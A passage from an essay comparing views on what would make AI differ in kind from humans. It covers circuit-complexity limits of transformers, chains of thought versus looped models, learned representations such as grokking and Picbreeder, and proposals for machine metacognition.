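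Barron and colleagues had to infer the limits of each design from what living animals have learned. The limits of an artificial network can in principle be proved. Researchers study its expressive power, the set of problems it could solve with the best possible settings, by comparing it with a circuit.

A circuit is a diagram of simple gates through which signals flow in one direction. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through, so it measures how long the calculation takes when as many gates as possible work in parallel.

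*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the class TC⁰ with circuits of this kind. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of the same depth can solve it at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the length. TC⁰ therefore contains the problems that a very wide machine can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, including some that one might not expect, such as multiplying two long numbers.

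A transformer that answers immediately, without a chain of thought, stays inside TC⁰. To process a longer text, it applies the same number of layers to more positions, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper. At each position, a layer compares numbers, takes a weighted average over the text and does a small further calculation on the result. A circuit of fixed depth can do each of these steps. The averaging is the step that needs majority gates, because it adds up as many numbers as there are positions. If a layer took 20 levels of gates, for example, a model with 50 layers would take 1,000 levels, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million.

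The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log *n* bits for an input of length *n*, roughly enough to write down a position in the text. A transformer with unlimited precision could do more, but no real computer has unlimited precision.

### Following 1,024 pointers

Some problems appear to need more stages as they get longer. One example uses numbered cards, each of which names another card. Card 1 might name card 700, card 700 might name card 32, and so on. The task is to find which card a player reaches by starting at card 1 and following 1,024 links. A player who follows one link at a time needs 1,024 steps, and each step can begin only after the previous one has finished.

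There is a quicker way if a clerk sits at every card. In the first round, each clerk looks up the card that their own card names, and copies the entry found there in place of the old one. Every card now leads two links ahead. In the second round, the clerks do the same with the new entries, and every card leads four links ahead. In symbols, if *f*ₖ(*i*) is the entry on card *i* after round *k*, then

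*f*ₖ₊₁(*i*) = *f*ₖ(*f*ₖ(*i*)),

and after *k* rounds each entry leads 2ᵏ links ahead. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten rounds are enough. A million links would take 20.

Doubling increases the total work. If there are 1,024 cards, the clerks make 10,240 lookups between them, ten times as many as the lone player. They finish sooner because they make 1,024 lookups at a time.

A transformer can imitate the clerks by using its attention heads for the lookups. Each round takes a fixed number of layers, so a model with enough layers for five rounds can follow 32 links by this method, and one with enough for ten can follow 1,024. But any fixed number of layers limits how long a chain the model can follow. Complexity theorists expect that no method avoids this limit, which would put the general problem outside TC⁰.

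The player's method corresponds to a chain of thought. The model writes down each card it reaches, reads it back and looks up the next, which takes 1,024 written steps but no extra layers. A looped transformer can also use the doubling method. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the length of the problem without adding parameters. Feedback in an insect's brain saves nerve cells in the same way.

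### Longer chains, more depth and loops

A chain of thought has to be fairly long before it helps. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) argue that about log *n* written steps add nothing. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten more, each either 0 or 1. There are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible chains. A circuit can check every chain at once, testing whether the model would have written each token after the tokens before it. Only one chain passes every test. Because the tests run in parallel, the circuit's depth does not grow, and the problem is still in TC⁰. With 1,024 written tokens there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, far too many to check this way.

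Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for chains of other lengths, here for an input of length *n*.

| Length of the chain of thought | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
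| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can solve |

By contrast, a small increase in depth helps a great deal. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a looped transformer with about log *n* repetitions can solve two problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. One is state tracking, or keeping a running record of something with a fixed number of possible states, such as the positions of the cups in a shell game. The other is graph connectivity, or determining whether any route leads from one point in a network to another.

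For connectivity, they apply the doubling method to a network in which each point can lead to many others. Let *B*ₖ(*i*, *j*) mean that some route of at most 2ᵏ links leads from point *i* to point *j*. Then *B*ₖ₊₁(*i*, *j*) holds exactly when *B*ₖ(*i*, *m*) and *B*ₖ(*m*, *j*) both hold for some midpoint *m*. Each repetition of the loop checks every possible midpoint at once and doubles the maximum route length the model can detect.

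Extra width is a poor substitute for extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model with a fixed number of layers stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length. This is the clearest mathematical objection to the idea that enlarging the same design is always enough. The objection is weaker against how developers enlarge models in practice, because they usually add layers as well as width, and the added layers help without changing the basic design.

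Looped models and chains of thought suit different calculations. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a calculation as a network of operations in which later operations use the results of earlier ones. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, arranged in three levels of four, two and one, and the additions on each level can happen at the same time. A chain of thought needs about as many steps as there are operations, while a looped model needs only about as many repetitions as there are levels, provided it is wide enough to hold all the intermediate results at once.

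Looping is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model reasons with its internal numerical states instead of text. Another is Coconut, which feeds the model's last internal state back to it in place of the next written token. Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning with about log *n* repetitions, where *n* is the input length, can solve any yes-or-no problem that a chain of thought with about (log *n*)² steps can. For an input of length 1,024, that would be about 10 repetitions compared with about 100 written steps.

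Chains of thought have their own advantage, because a model can choose its written tokens at random and so estimate a quantity by sampling. The latent models that Xu and Sato study make no random choices between one output token and the next.

No design is best at everything, even for one family of problems. As with nervous systems, each design saves one resource by using more of another. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) considers questions made of nested smaller questions, such as which US state's highest mountain is the lowest. A deep transformer answers all the sub-questions at one level together but needs more layers as the number of levels grows. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, needs very little memory if the items arrive in a convenient order, but in the worst order it needs memory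 in proportion to the size of the question. A model with a chain of thought needs few parameters but takes many steps.

These results suggest that language models have already had one architectural change of the kind this view describes. A transformer that answers at once probably cannot solve many easy problems beyond a certain length, while the same transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time. It is a change in control flow, because the output now returns as input. (Transformers had earlier displaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM, so the chain of thought brought back a kind of feedback that the field had given up.)

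Looping would add less to a model that already writes long chains of thought. It would let the model solve some yes-or-no problems in far fewer consecutive steps, but it would not add to those the model could solve in polynomial time. This is more than ordinary speed under the growth test, because the advantage of 10 rounds over 1,024 steps keeps widening as the chain of pointers gets longer. It counts under the ability test only when the time matters, as with the weather forecast that arrives too late.

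### Assumptions without proofs

Almost every claim here that a design cannot solve a problem depends on an unproved assumption. Yehudai and colleagues assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class whose circuits have ordinary gates with at most a fixed number of inputs and a depth that may grow as log *n*. State tracking is in NC¹, and its harder forms are as difficult as any problem in that class. If the two classes turned out to be the same, fixed-depth circuits could track state, and this argument for a limit on transformers would fail.

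AI systems proved so many theorems in 2026 that old lists of open problems are no longer reliable. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that it was still an open question whether TC⁰ contains everything solvable in polynomial time. The best-known complexity results from that autumn do not answer it. OpenAI's proof that L = BPL shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

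*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how little anyone can prove about circuits without a limit on depth. For problems solvable in polynomial time, the best result is that some need about 3.5 gates per bit of input. Mathematicians believe that many need vastly more, but cannot prove it.

Expert belief has also become weaker evidence than it was. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in the field had relied. The hypothesis was that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic*, researchers who took the crucial idea from an Anthropic model refuted two half-century-old conjectures about how fast computers can solve certain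 problems about sums and shortest paths. The margin was tiny in those two cases, with one exponent falling from 2 to 1.9992. Equality between TC⁰ and NC¹ would be a more drastic surprise, but it is harder than it was a year earlier to dismiss the possibility just because experts do.

The advantage of random chains of thought depends on an assumption that seems even more doubtful. Xu and Sato assume that some counting problems have efficient approximate solutions only if the method can use randomness. Most complexity theorists expect the opposite, that every efficient random method has an efficient deterministic equivalent (P = BPP). A slightly stronger form of this conjecture would contradict Xu and Sato's assumption. Aaronson lists P = BPP among the problems that OpenAI's October release left unsolved. Even if the conjecture is true, random sampling might remain useful in practice, because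 the deterministic equivalent could be unknown or very slow.

An equality between classes would not necessarily help anyone build a better model either, because "polynomial" permits any fixed power of the input length. In the argument about short chains of thought, for example, with a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of chains to check would grow as about the seventeenth power of the input length. TC⁰ allows circuits of that size, but nobody could build them.

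### Inputs of limited length

The theorems also concern inputs of every length, while real models have a maximum input length. For any given maximum, a transformer with enough layers can solve either of Merrill and Sabharwal's problems without loops. Their constructions need about 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers to track state over *n* symbols, and 2 log₂ *n* + 18 to determine connectivity in a network of *n* points. A transformer with 80 layers, about as many as a large model of 2024 had, can therefore track state over 262,144 symbols or determine connectivity in a network of about two billion points.

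The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the construction for connectivity also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for recording each combination of start, midpoint and end. For only 1,024 points, that is more than a billion tokens, so the practical obstacle would be the number of tokens rather than depth.

Still, the calculation weakens any argument that infers a particular model's limits directly from TC⁰. A limit that first applies at 300,000 symbols would rarely matter for a task with 300. The theory more reliably predicts how the required computation grows. Each time the problem doubles in size, a model should need a few more layers or twice as many written steps. Researchers can check this pattern on models of modest size.

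### What trained models do

Expressive power is what a network can compute with the best possible parameter settings, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on ordinary transformers without loops. Each token stood for one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and after every token the model had to give the combined effect of all those so far. They trained models of different depths and widths on 100 million sequences, and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate.

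Depth had close to the predicted effect. Each doubling of the length took about 4.8 extra layers, compared with 4 in the construction. The fitted line implies that going from 6 to 24 layers increased the length the models could handle from about 23 tokens to about 310. Width helped much less. An eightfold increase, from 128 to 1,024, raised that length only from about 9 tokens to about 30, although it multiplies the number of parameters by far more than the extra layers do.

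The trained models did better than the theory guarantees, since the construction needs 25 layers for a sequence of 32 tokens. But Merrill and Sabharwal kept only the best of several training runs at each size, so their experiment shows what training can achieve, which may differ from what it usually achieves.

Xu and Sato compared looped transformers with chains of thought on four small tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string of symbols into another.

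| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

Looped models generally needed fewer loops than chain-of-thought models needed written steps. In the first task, accuracy rose from 0.8 per cent with four loops to 100 per cent with six, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items by doubling. With enough steps, however, chains of thought did slightly better on connectivity and edit distance. They also had the predicted advantage in random sampling. When the task was to colour a network at random so that no two neighbours matched, the looped model kept producing a small subset of the valid colourings, while the chain of thought spread its answers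 more evenly.

Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps makes the looped model look more efficient than it is, because each loop recalculates every position in the text, while each written step adds only one. Xu and Sato reply that the waiting time is similar, since modern chips handle many positions in parallel. They have a fair point about speed, but the loops still use more computation, just as the clerks make more lookups than the lone player.

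Xu and Sato also gave the models a lot of help in training. They trained the chain-of-thought models on worked steps from known algorithms, and on some tasks gave the looped models easier problems first. They chose looped transformers over Coconut partly because they found the looped models easier to train. The results therefore support the claim that these designs can learn the efficient method when someone already knows it, which is easier than discovering a method from ordinary text.

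In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) show how to move part of a chain of thought into loops inside the model. If the model does 32 steps internally for each token it writes, for example, a chain of 1,024 tokens shrinks to 32. Ordinary training on next-token prediction would check the result of each group of 32 steps but none of the steps in between. Zhou and Lu conjecture that this makes such a calculation difficult to learn, but they ran no experiments to test the conjecture. Their construction also assumes that the model begins with the right information in its memory, and does not count the work of putting it there.

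If the conjecture is right, an architecture could make an efficient method possible while removing the written steps from which a model would most easily learn it. Barron and colleagues hold that a new architecture matters for what descendants can go on to evolve, so their proposal depends on how easily evolution can reach what an architecture makes possible. The theorems about transformers leave that question open, because they describe the best settings a design allows, not how easily training or evolution could reach them.

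## The view that new forms of representation make the difference

Two systems with the same architecture can encode the same information in different forms. Each form, called a representation, makes some tasks easy and others hard. On the representational view, a difference in kind arises when a mind or machine acquires a better representation. Its proponents rely mainly on comparisons between humans and other animals, and some now look for the same effect inside neural networks.

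### Multiplying 48 by 27

In ordinary numerals, a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. To multiply 48 by 27, a pupil works out 48 × 7 = 336 and 48 × 20 = 960, then adds them to get 1,296. This takes four single-digit multiplications and some carrying.

In Roman numerals the problem is XLVIII times XXVII. One way to solve it on paper is to write 48 out as XXXXVIII and multiply each of its eight letters by each of the five in XXVII. The 40 products add up to 8 Cs, 6 Ls, 16 Xs, 6 Vs and 6 Is, which the pupil must then exchange for letters of higher value to reach MCCXCVI.

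That is ten times as many products, but a fast enough clerk could make up the difference. No decimal digit needs more than five Roman letters, so the Roman method never takes more than 25 times as many products, however long the numbers. Both systems do far better on the growth test than tally marks, which need 1,296 strokes just to record the answer. Ordinary digits clearly beat Roman numerals on the learning test. A pupil who knows the products of the digits 0 to 9 can multiply numbers of any length, whereas Roman numerals need new letters for larger numbers, and each new letter adds more products to learn.

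A representation that makes some facts obvious usually hides others. In decimal, it is easy to see that 10,000 is a power of ten, but most people would have to work out that 4,096 is a power of two. In binary, 4,096 is a 1 followed by twelve zeros, which makes it easy to recognize as a power of two.

The Roman example is complicated by the fact that nobody calculated with Roman numerals. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, people moved counters on a board with lines for ones, tens and so on, using methods much like modern ones, and wrote down the result in numerals. A poor notation need not limit people who can translate it into a better one, or a language model that can pass a sum to a calculator. Claims about representation should therefore consider all the forms a system can use.

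### Relations between relations

Charles Darwin held that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong and that the difference is one of representation. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. Their relational reinterpretation hypothesis is that only people can treat such relations as examples of a more abstract relation, in which each thing has a role. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though the bird does not look like the dog and the nest does not look like the doghouse.

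Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of what looks like a test of this ability. An animal that sees two identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees two different objects, EF, has to choose GH over JJ. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass without comparing any relations, by choosing the pair that is about as varied as the first.

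Entropy, a measure of variety, can help tell the two explanations apart. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so 16 different icons have 4 bits and two have 1 bit. Identical icons have 0 bits, however many there are. Fagot and colleagues (2001) trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then cut the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical, but fell to chance when they were different. We would expect this of an animal judging variety, because an entropy of 1 bit is harder to tell from 0 than an entropy of 4 bits.

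The experiment is clever, but it shows only how two baboons solved one task, which doesn't establish what baboons cannot do. Other baboons have learned to classify two objects as "the same" if both were things they had eaten, whatever they looked like. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks that Penn and colleagues may be dismissing animals too quickly. Nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and Wasserman suggests that animals given the same experiences might get further toward it.

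Suddendorf (2008) objects that the gap only looks like a break because all our closest relatives are extinct. In Adler's terms, the difference in kind would be merely apparent. Suddendorf also thinks it is too early to attribute the whole gap to one trait. The point about extinction matters a great deal for how the human mind evolved, but much less for what it can do now, because the loss of intermediate species did not change the width of the gap.

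Penn and colleagues are also closer to Darwin than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. They describe the gap as a difference in how closely a mind approximates a symbol system, which stores symbols and combines them by rules. In their reply to critics, they conclude that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries.

A change in size might itself cause a change of representation. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, suggest that larger brains allowed our ancestors to remember events in finer detail. Someone who remembers a thorn as sharp, pointed and able to tear flesh can connect it with hunting and perhaps think of an arrowhead, whereas a vaguer memory offers fewer connections. The account is speculative, but if right, the representational view and the view that more of the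 same is enough could both be true of human evolution.

### Mental programs

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), propose that people combine symbols into short internal programs. In one experiment, volunteers saw the eight corners of an octagon marked in sequence and had to reproduce the order. They made mistakes more than half the time when the order was irregular, but did much better with zigzags and squares, although every sequence had eight points. Dehaene and colleagues explain this by the length of the shortest program that produces each sequence. The program for a zigzag repeats one instruction four times, which is to jump to the mirror-image point, starting one corner further along. The program for two squares is a loop inside a loop, in which the inner loop turns 90 degrees four times and the outer loop runs it twice. An irregular order has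 no short program, so a person has to remember all eight points.

Program length predicted how hard people would find each sequence. Preschool children and Amazonian adults with little or no schooling also did better with regular patterns. Brain scans showed that the task activated areas linked to arithmetic but not the main language areas, which is evidence against the idea that spoken language explains everything distinctive about human thought.

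Dehaene and colleagues compared people and baboons on a test of picking the odd shape out of six. Five are copies of the same four-sided figure, turned and resized, and the sixth has one corner out of place. People find the odd shape much more easily among squares or rectangles than among irregular figures. Twenty baboons did no better with squares, even after extensive training. A standard computer model of vision predicted the baboons' errors, while a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides predicted those of educated people. A mixture of the two models best fitted preschoolers and adults without schooling, so these groups differ less sharply from baboons.

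Two crows have since shown a sensitivity to geometric regularity that the baboons did not. Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, trained the birds to find the odd one out among other kinds of shape, then showed them sets of four-sided figures for the first time. Over the first 60 trials, one crow was right 48 per cent of the time and the other 57 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Over the whole experiment they did better with more regular figures, and this advantage was there from the start.

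Schmidbauer and colleagues trained the crows to a stricter standard than was used for the baboons, and moved the corner by 75 per cent of the average distance between corners rather than 33 per cent. Despite these differences, the result is a problem for Dehaene and colleagues, because either crows probably have mental programs too, or doing better with squares does not require such programs and is weak evidence that people use them. The octagon experiments avoid this problem, because the length of the program predicted how well people remembered. In a similar test with only four locations, monkeys took thousands of trials to learn the task and showed no sign of noticing the patterns.

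### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell apply a similar idea to language models. As the discussion of emergent abilities on benchmarks mentioned, they reserve the word "emergence" for systems that form a new and simpler internal description. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation.
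- **Criticality:** the organisation changes rapidly at some point, as when water freezes.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses a condensed description to work better or more cheaply.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up everything else.
- **Generalisation:** what the system learned for one task helps it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but it cannot notice that two of its functions are alike or adapt one of them to a new purpose. Physicists did something like this when they used the inverse-square law to describe gravity, electric forces and the fading of sound. Intelligence in this sense means explaining more and more with a few basic ideas, while using little time or energy. Krakauer and colleagues think language models show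 capability at best, and compare them to a vast collection of calculators.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a model trained on humanity's writing has less to work out for itself, because language already contains so much. Its skills are therefore weaker evidence that it has found a simpler description of the world. They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together in two different contexts. The learners' brains developed a pattern of activity that tracked the context, and a person who was told the rule formed the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet shown this kind of change in a language model.

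Later evidence has weakened some of this doubt. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures for which their training text contained no proofs to copy, because none existed. This makes it much harder to hold that models only recall stored solutions or apply fixed procedures. However, a proof does not show how efficiently a system found it, and Krakauer and colleagues point out that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative. On their definition, a machine could surpass every living mathematician and still lack intelligence if it did so by enormous effort. This definition is consistent, but it makes the doubt less relevant to whether a machine differs in kind from people. For that question, efficiency matters when it changes what the machine can do or learn with realistic resources.

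### Numbers as angles

Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the network, and researchers have found some in small networks. Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a transformer that added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network first memorised the answers in its training data. It later came to represent each number as an angle, so that it added two numbers by turning the clock's hand through one angle and then the other.

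The network encodes the number *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each hour. It combines two numbers using a standard rule of trigonometry,

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and the matching rule for sines. It then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

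One value of *k* is not enough in practice. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With *k* = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. An answer that is off by 48 scores 0.998 with *k* = 40, but −0.89 with *k* = 1. When the network adds up the scores for several values of *k*, the correct answer has a much higher total than the wrong ones.

This looks like an emergent capability by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, because a handful of angles replaced thousands of separate answers and also worked for sums outside the training set. Nobody had programmed the network to use angles, although the trigonometry is centuries old.

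Krakauer and colleagues discuss a less clear case, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. Researchers found a record of the board inside the transformer, which suggested a compact model of the game. Another study concluded that this record was more like a large "bag of heuristics".

Networks can take a long time to find a compact representation. One example is modular division. Modulo 97, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It got at least 99 per cent of these right after fewer than 1,000 training steps, but for tens of thousands more it got almost none of the other half right. It took about 79,000 steps to reach 99 per cent on them. This delay is another case of grokking. The regular patterns behind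 the general solution were visible inside the network in blurred form before its answers improved, as Nanda and colleagues had found for addition.

### Chess concepts that people can learn

A machine's representation would be more interesting if it contained something people did not know. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal states for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did.

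Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, it is hard to separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had useful ideas that were new to the best human players and that they could learn.

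A concept that grandmasters can pick up from a few examples is hard to see as evidence of a different kind of mind. But the researchers had discarded every concept that the weaker network could not learn, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. That knowledge would matter most to someone who expects a difference in kind.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

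Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that ordinary training usually finds good representations. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from a set of 15. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. The picture therefore shows the network's entire output, and researchers can draw a similar picture of the output of each unit inside the network.

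Picbreeder's users had bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network of the same layout to reproduce it. This is the usual training method, which adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and particular units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing one parameter can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. The trained network has almost no symmetry before its final layer, and changing any parameter only distorts the picture.

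Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. If a model uses different mechanisms to add different things, improving one will not help the others. Fracture would then limit what a model can learn later, even if its present answers were perfect.

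Six trials on a model from 2020 are thin evidence about current language models, and Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear as models grow. They reply that the internal representation may still be fractured, as it is in the network trained to reproduce the skull image. That is possible, but then good performance cannot count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires examining the model's internals.

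The skull comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of gradient descent, because the network trained on every point in the picture. It could succeed by memorising them all, and there were no new cases where a better representation would have helped. Gradient descent did find a compact representation for modular addition, where the network could answer new sums only by using a general method. The skull shows that perfect output does not guarantee a good representation, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a network has to deal with cases it has not seen.

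### Training for regularity

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, tested whether gradient descent would do better if it aimed for regularity directly. They added a helper network that tries to squeeze the main network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones. The main network learns to minimise

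total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. When they trained a network to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder in this way, its internal patterns became visibly more symmetrical, though not in every run.

They then used the method on division modulo 97. The comparison group had only weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small, and took a median of 98,000 steps to solve the new problems. The best version of the helper cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the helper cut the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with it never solved the new problems.

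Some of the benefit came from the bottleneck alone. In one version, a helper whose random settings never changed reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and a helper that learned reduced it to 13,000. These figures don't include the extra computation the helper needs for each step.

This is good evidence that pressure towards regular representations can make a network generalise sooner, but it doesn't yet show a new ability, because every network in the comparison groups eventually solved the same problems. Sheppard and colleagues hope the method will also help models keep learning new things, which would better test whether the representation makes a difference in kind. Their experiments so far cover small networks that draw pictures and a two-layer transformer that does arithmetic.

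## The view that metacognition makes the difference

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one learns to direct it. People noticed that small networks were slow to find general solutions and designed the helper network that made them quicker. On the metacognitive view, a system that could do both for itself would differ in kind from one that could not. A good architecture or representation gives a system good methods, but metacognition would also let it find out which of its methods fail and replace them.

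### Monitoring and control

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published a model in 1990 in which thinking takes place on two levels. The object level deals with the task, and the meta level keeps a simplified model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word on the tip of the tongue. The speaker notices through monitoring that the search for the word has stalled, then uses control to give up the search and describe the word's meaning instead.

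Suppose a student revises by rereading her notes, does badly in tests, and works out that rereading only makes the material feel familiar. She then starts testing herself instead, and learns more in every later course, even in subjects that are new to her. Metacognition could pass the learning test in this way. Barron and colleagues also treat a similar ability, reflection, as what distinguishes the human nervous system.

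### Proposals for building it

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that metacognition is the main thing today's AI lacks. They focus on problems that nobody can solve by calculation, for example because the values at stake are not comparable or the possible outcomes cannot be listed. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, but the rules can conflict. A leading cardiologist might follow "trust your own judgement" or "trust whoever knows more". She should defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, but she cannot learn that from either rule. People need metacognition to choose between such rules, find the information the rules require, and reject a result that makes no sense.

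They think ordinary training is poorly suited to teaching metacognition because it scores a model's output and not its choice of strategy. They suggest making a system pause when its confidence falls below a threshold, adding a separate module that looks for faults in its reasoning, or having a controller choose among more specialised modules. They predict, but have not shown, that the result would be more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. Most of these benefits would make a system more dependable rather than give it new abilities.

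A more detailed design comes from Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. The Common Model is a standard outline of a human-like mind, based on several long-running programs that simulate thought. A working memory holds the current situation and goals, and a store of learned procedures responds to it by choosing one action at a time. Some designers put a supervising module on top of such a system. Laird and colleagues instead let the system's ordinary reasoning work on information about itself. This takes three additions to the model:

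- a signal from each module about how its work is going, such as a failed memory search
- a memory of past episodes of the system's own reasoning
- a way to hold imagined situations without confusing them with the real one

They describe a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the episode and finds that it kept closing the door only to open it again. It imagines leaving the door open while items remain, and learns to do that. The robot has replaced a failing method, as the metacognitive view requires, but the instructor noticed the failure.

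Systems of this general kind are not new. Nolte and colleagues found 36 architectures that keep a memory of their own processing, a technique they trace back to at least 1991. Designers have used it to diagnose errors, repair faults and set new learning goals, but they share no benchmarks and often reinvent one another's work. Language models advanced much further in those decades without any such module. This suggests that a meta level is worth little without a capable object level to steer, but it does not show what a meta level would add to a capable one.

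### How to measure it

The simplest tests measure how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it withholds the 25 answers it is least confident about, and 20 of those are wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises to about 87 per cent. Withholding 25 at random would leave its accuracy near 70 per cent.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
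|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 75 most confident answers | 65 | 10 | 87% |
| 75 answers chosen at random | about 53 | about 22 | about 70% |

This ability is called sensitivity, and it differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A model that stated 70 per cent confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated here, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

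A common measure of sensitivity is the type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the model in the example had only two levels of confidence, "keep" and "withhold", and ties counted as half, its score would be

(65/70 × 20/30) + ½ × (65/70 × 10/30 + 5/70 × 20/30) ≈ 0.80.

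This measure partly reflects skill at the task itself. Someone with sharp eyesight, for example, will usually have more reliable confidence about what they saw because they have better evidence. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction called the M-ratio. It divides meta-d′, the level of skill that the confidence ratings imply, by d′, the skill that the answers show. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that they lose some of it. The correction may be incomplete, since *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes recent challenges to the belief that the ratio is independent of task skill.

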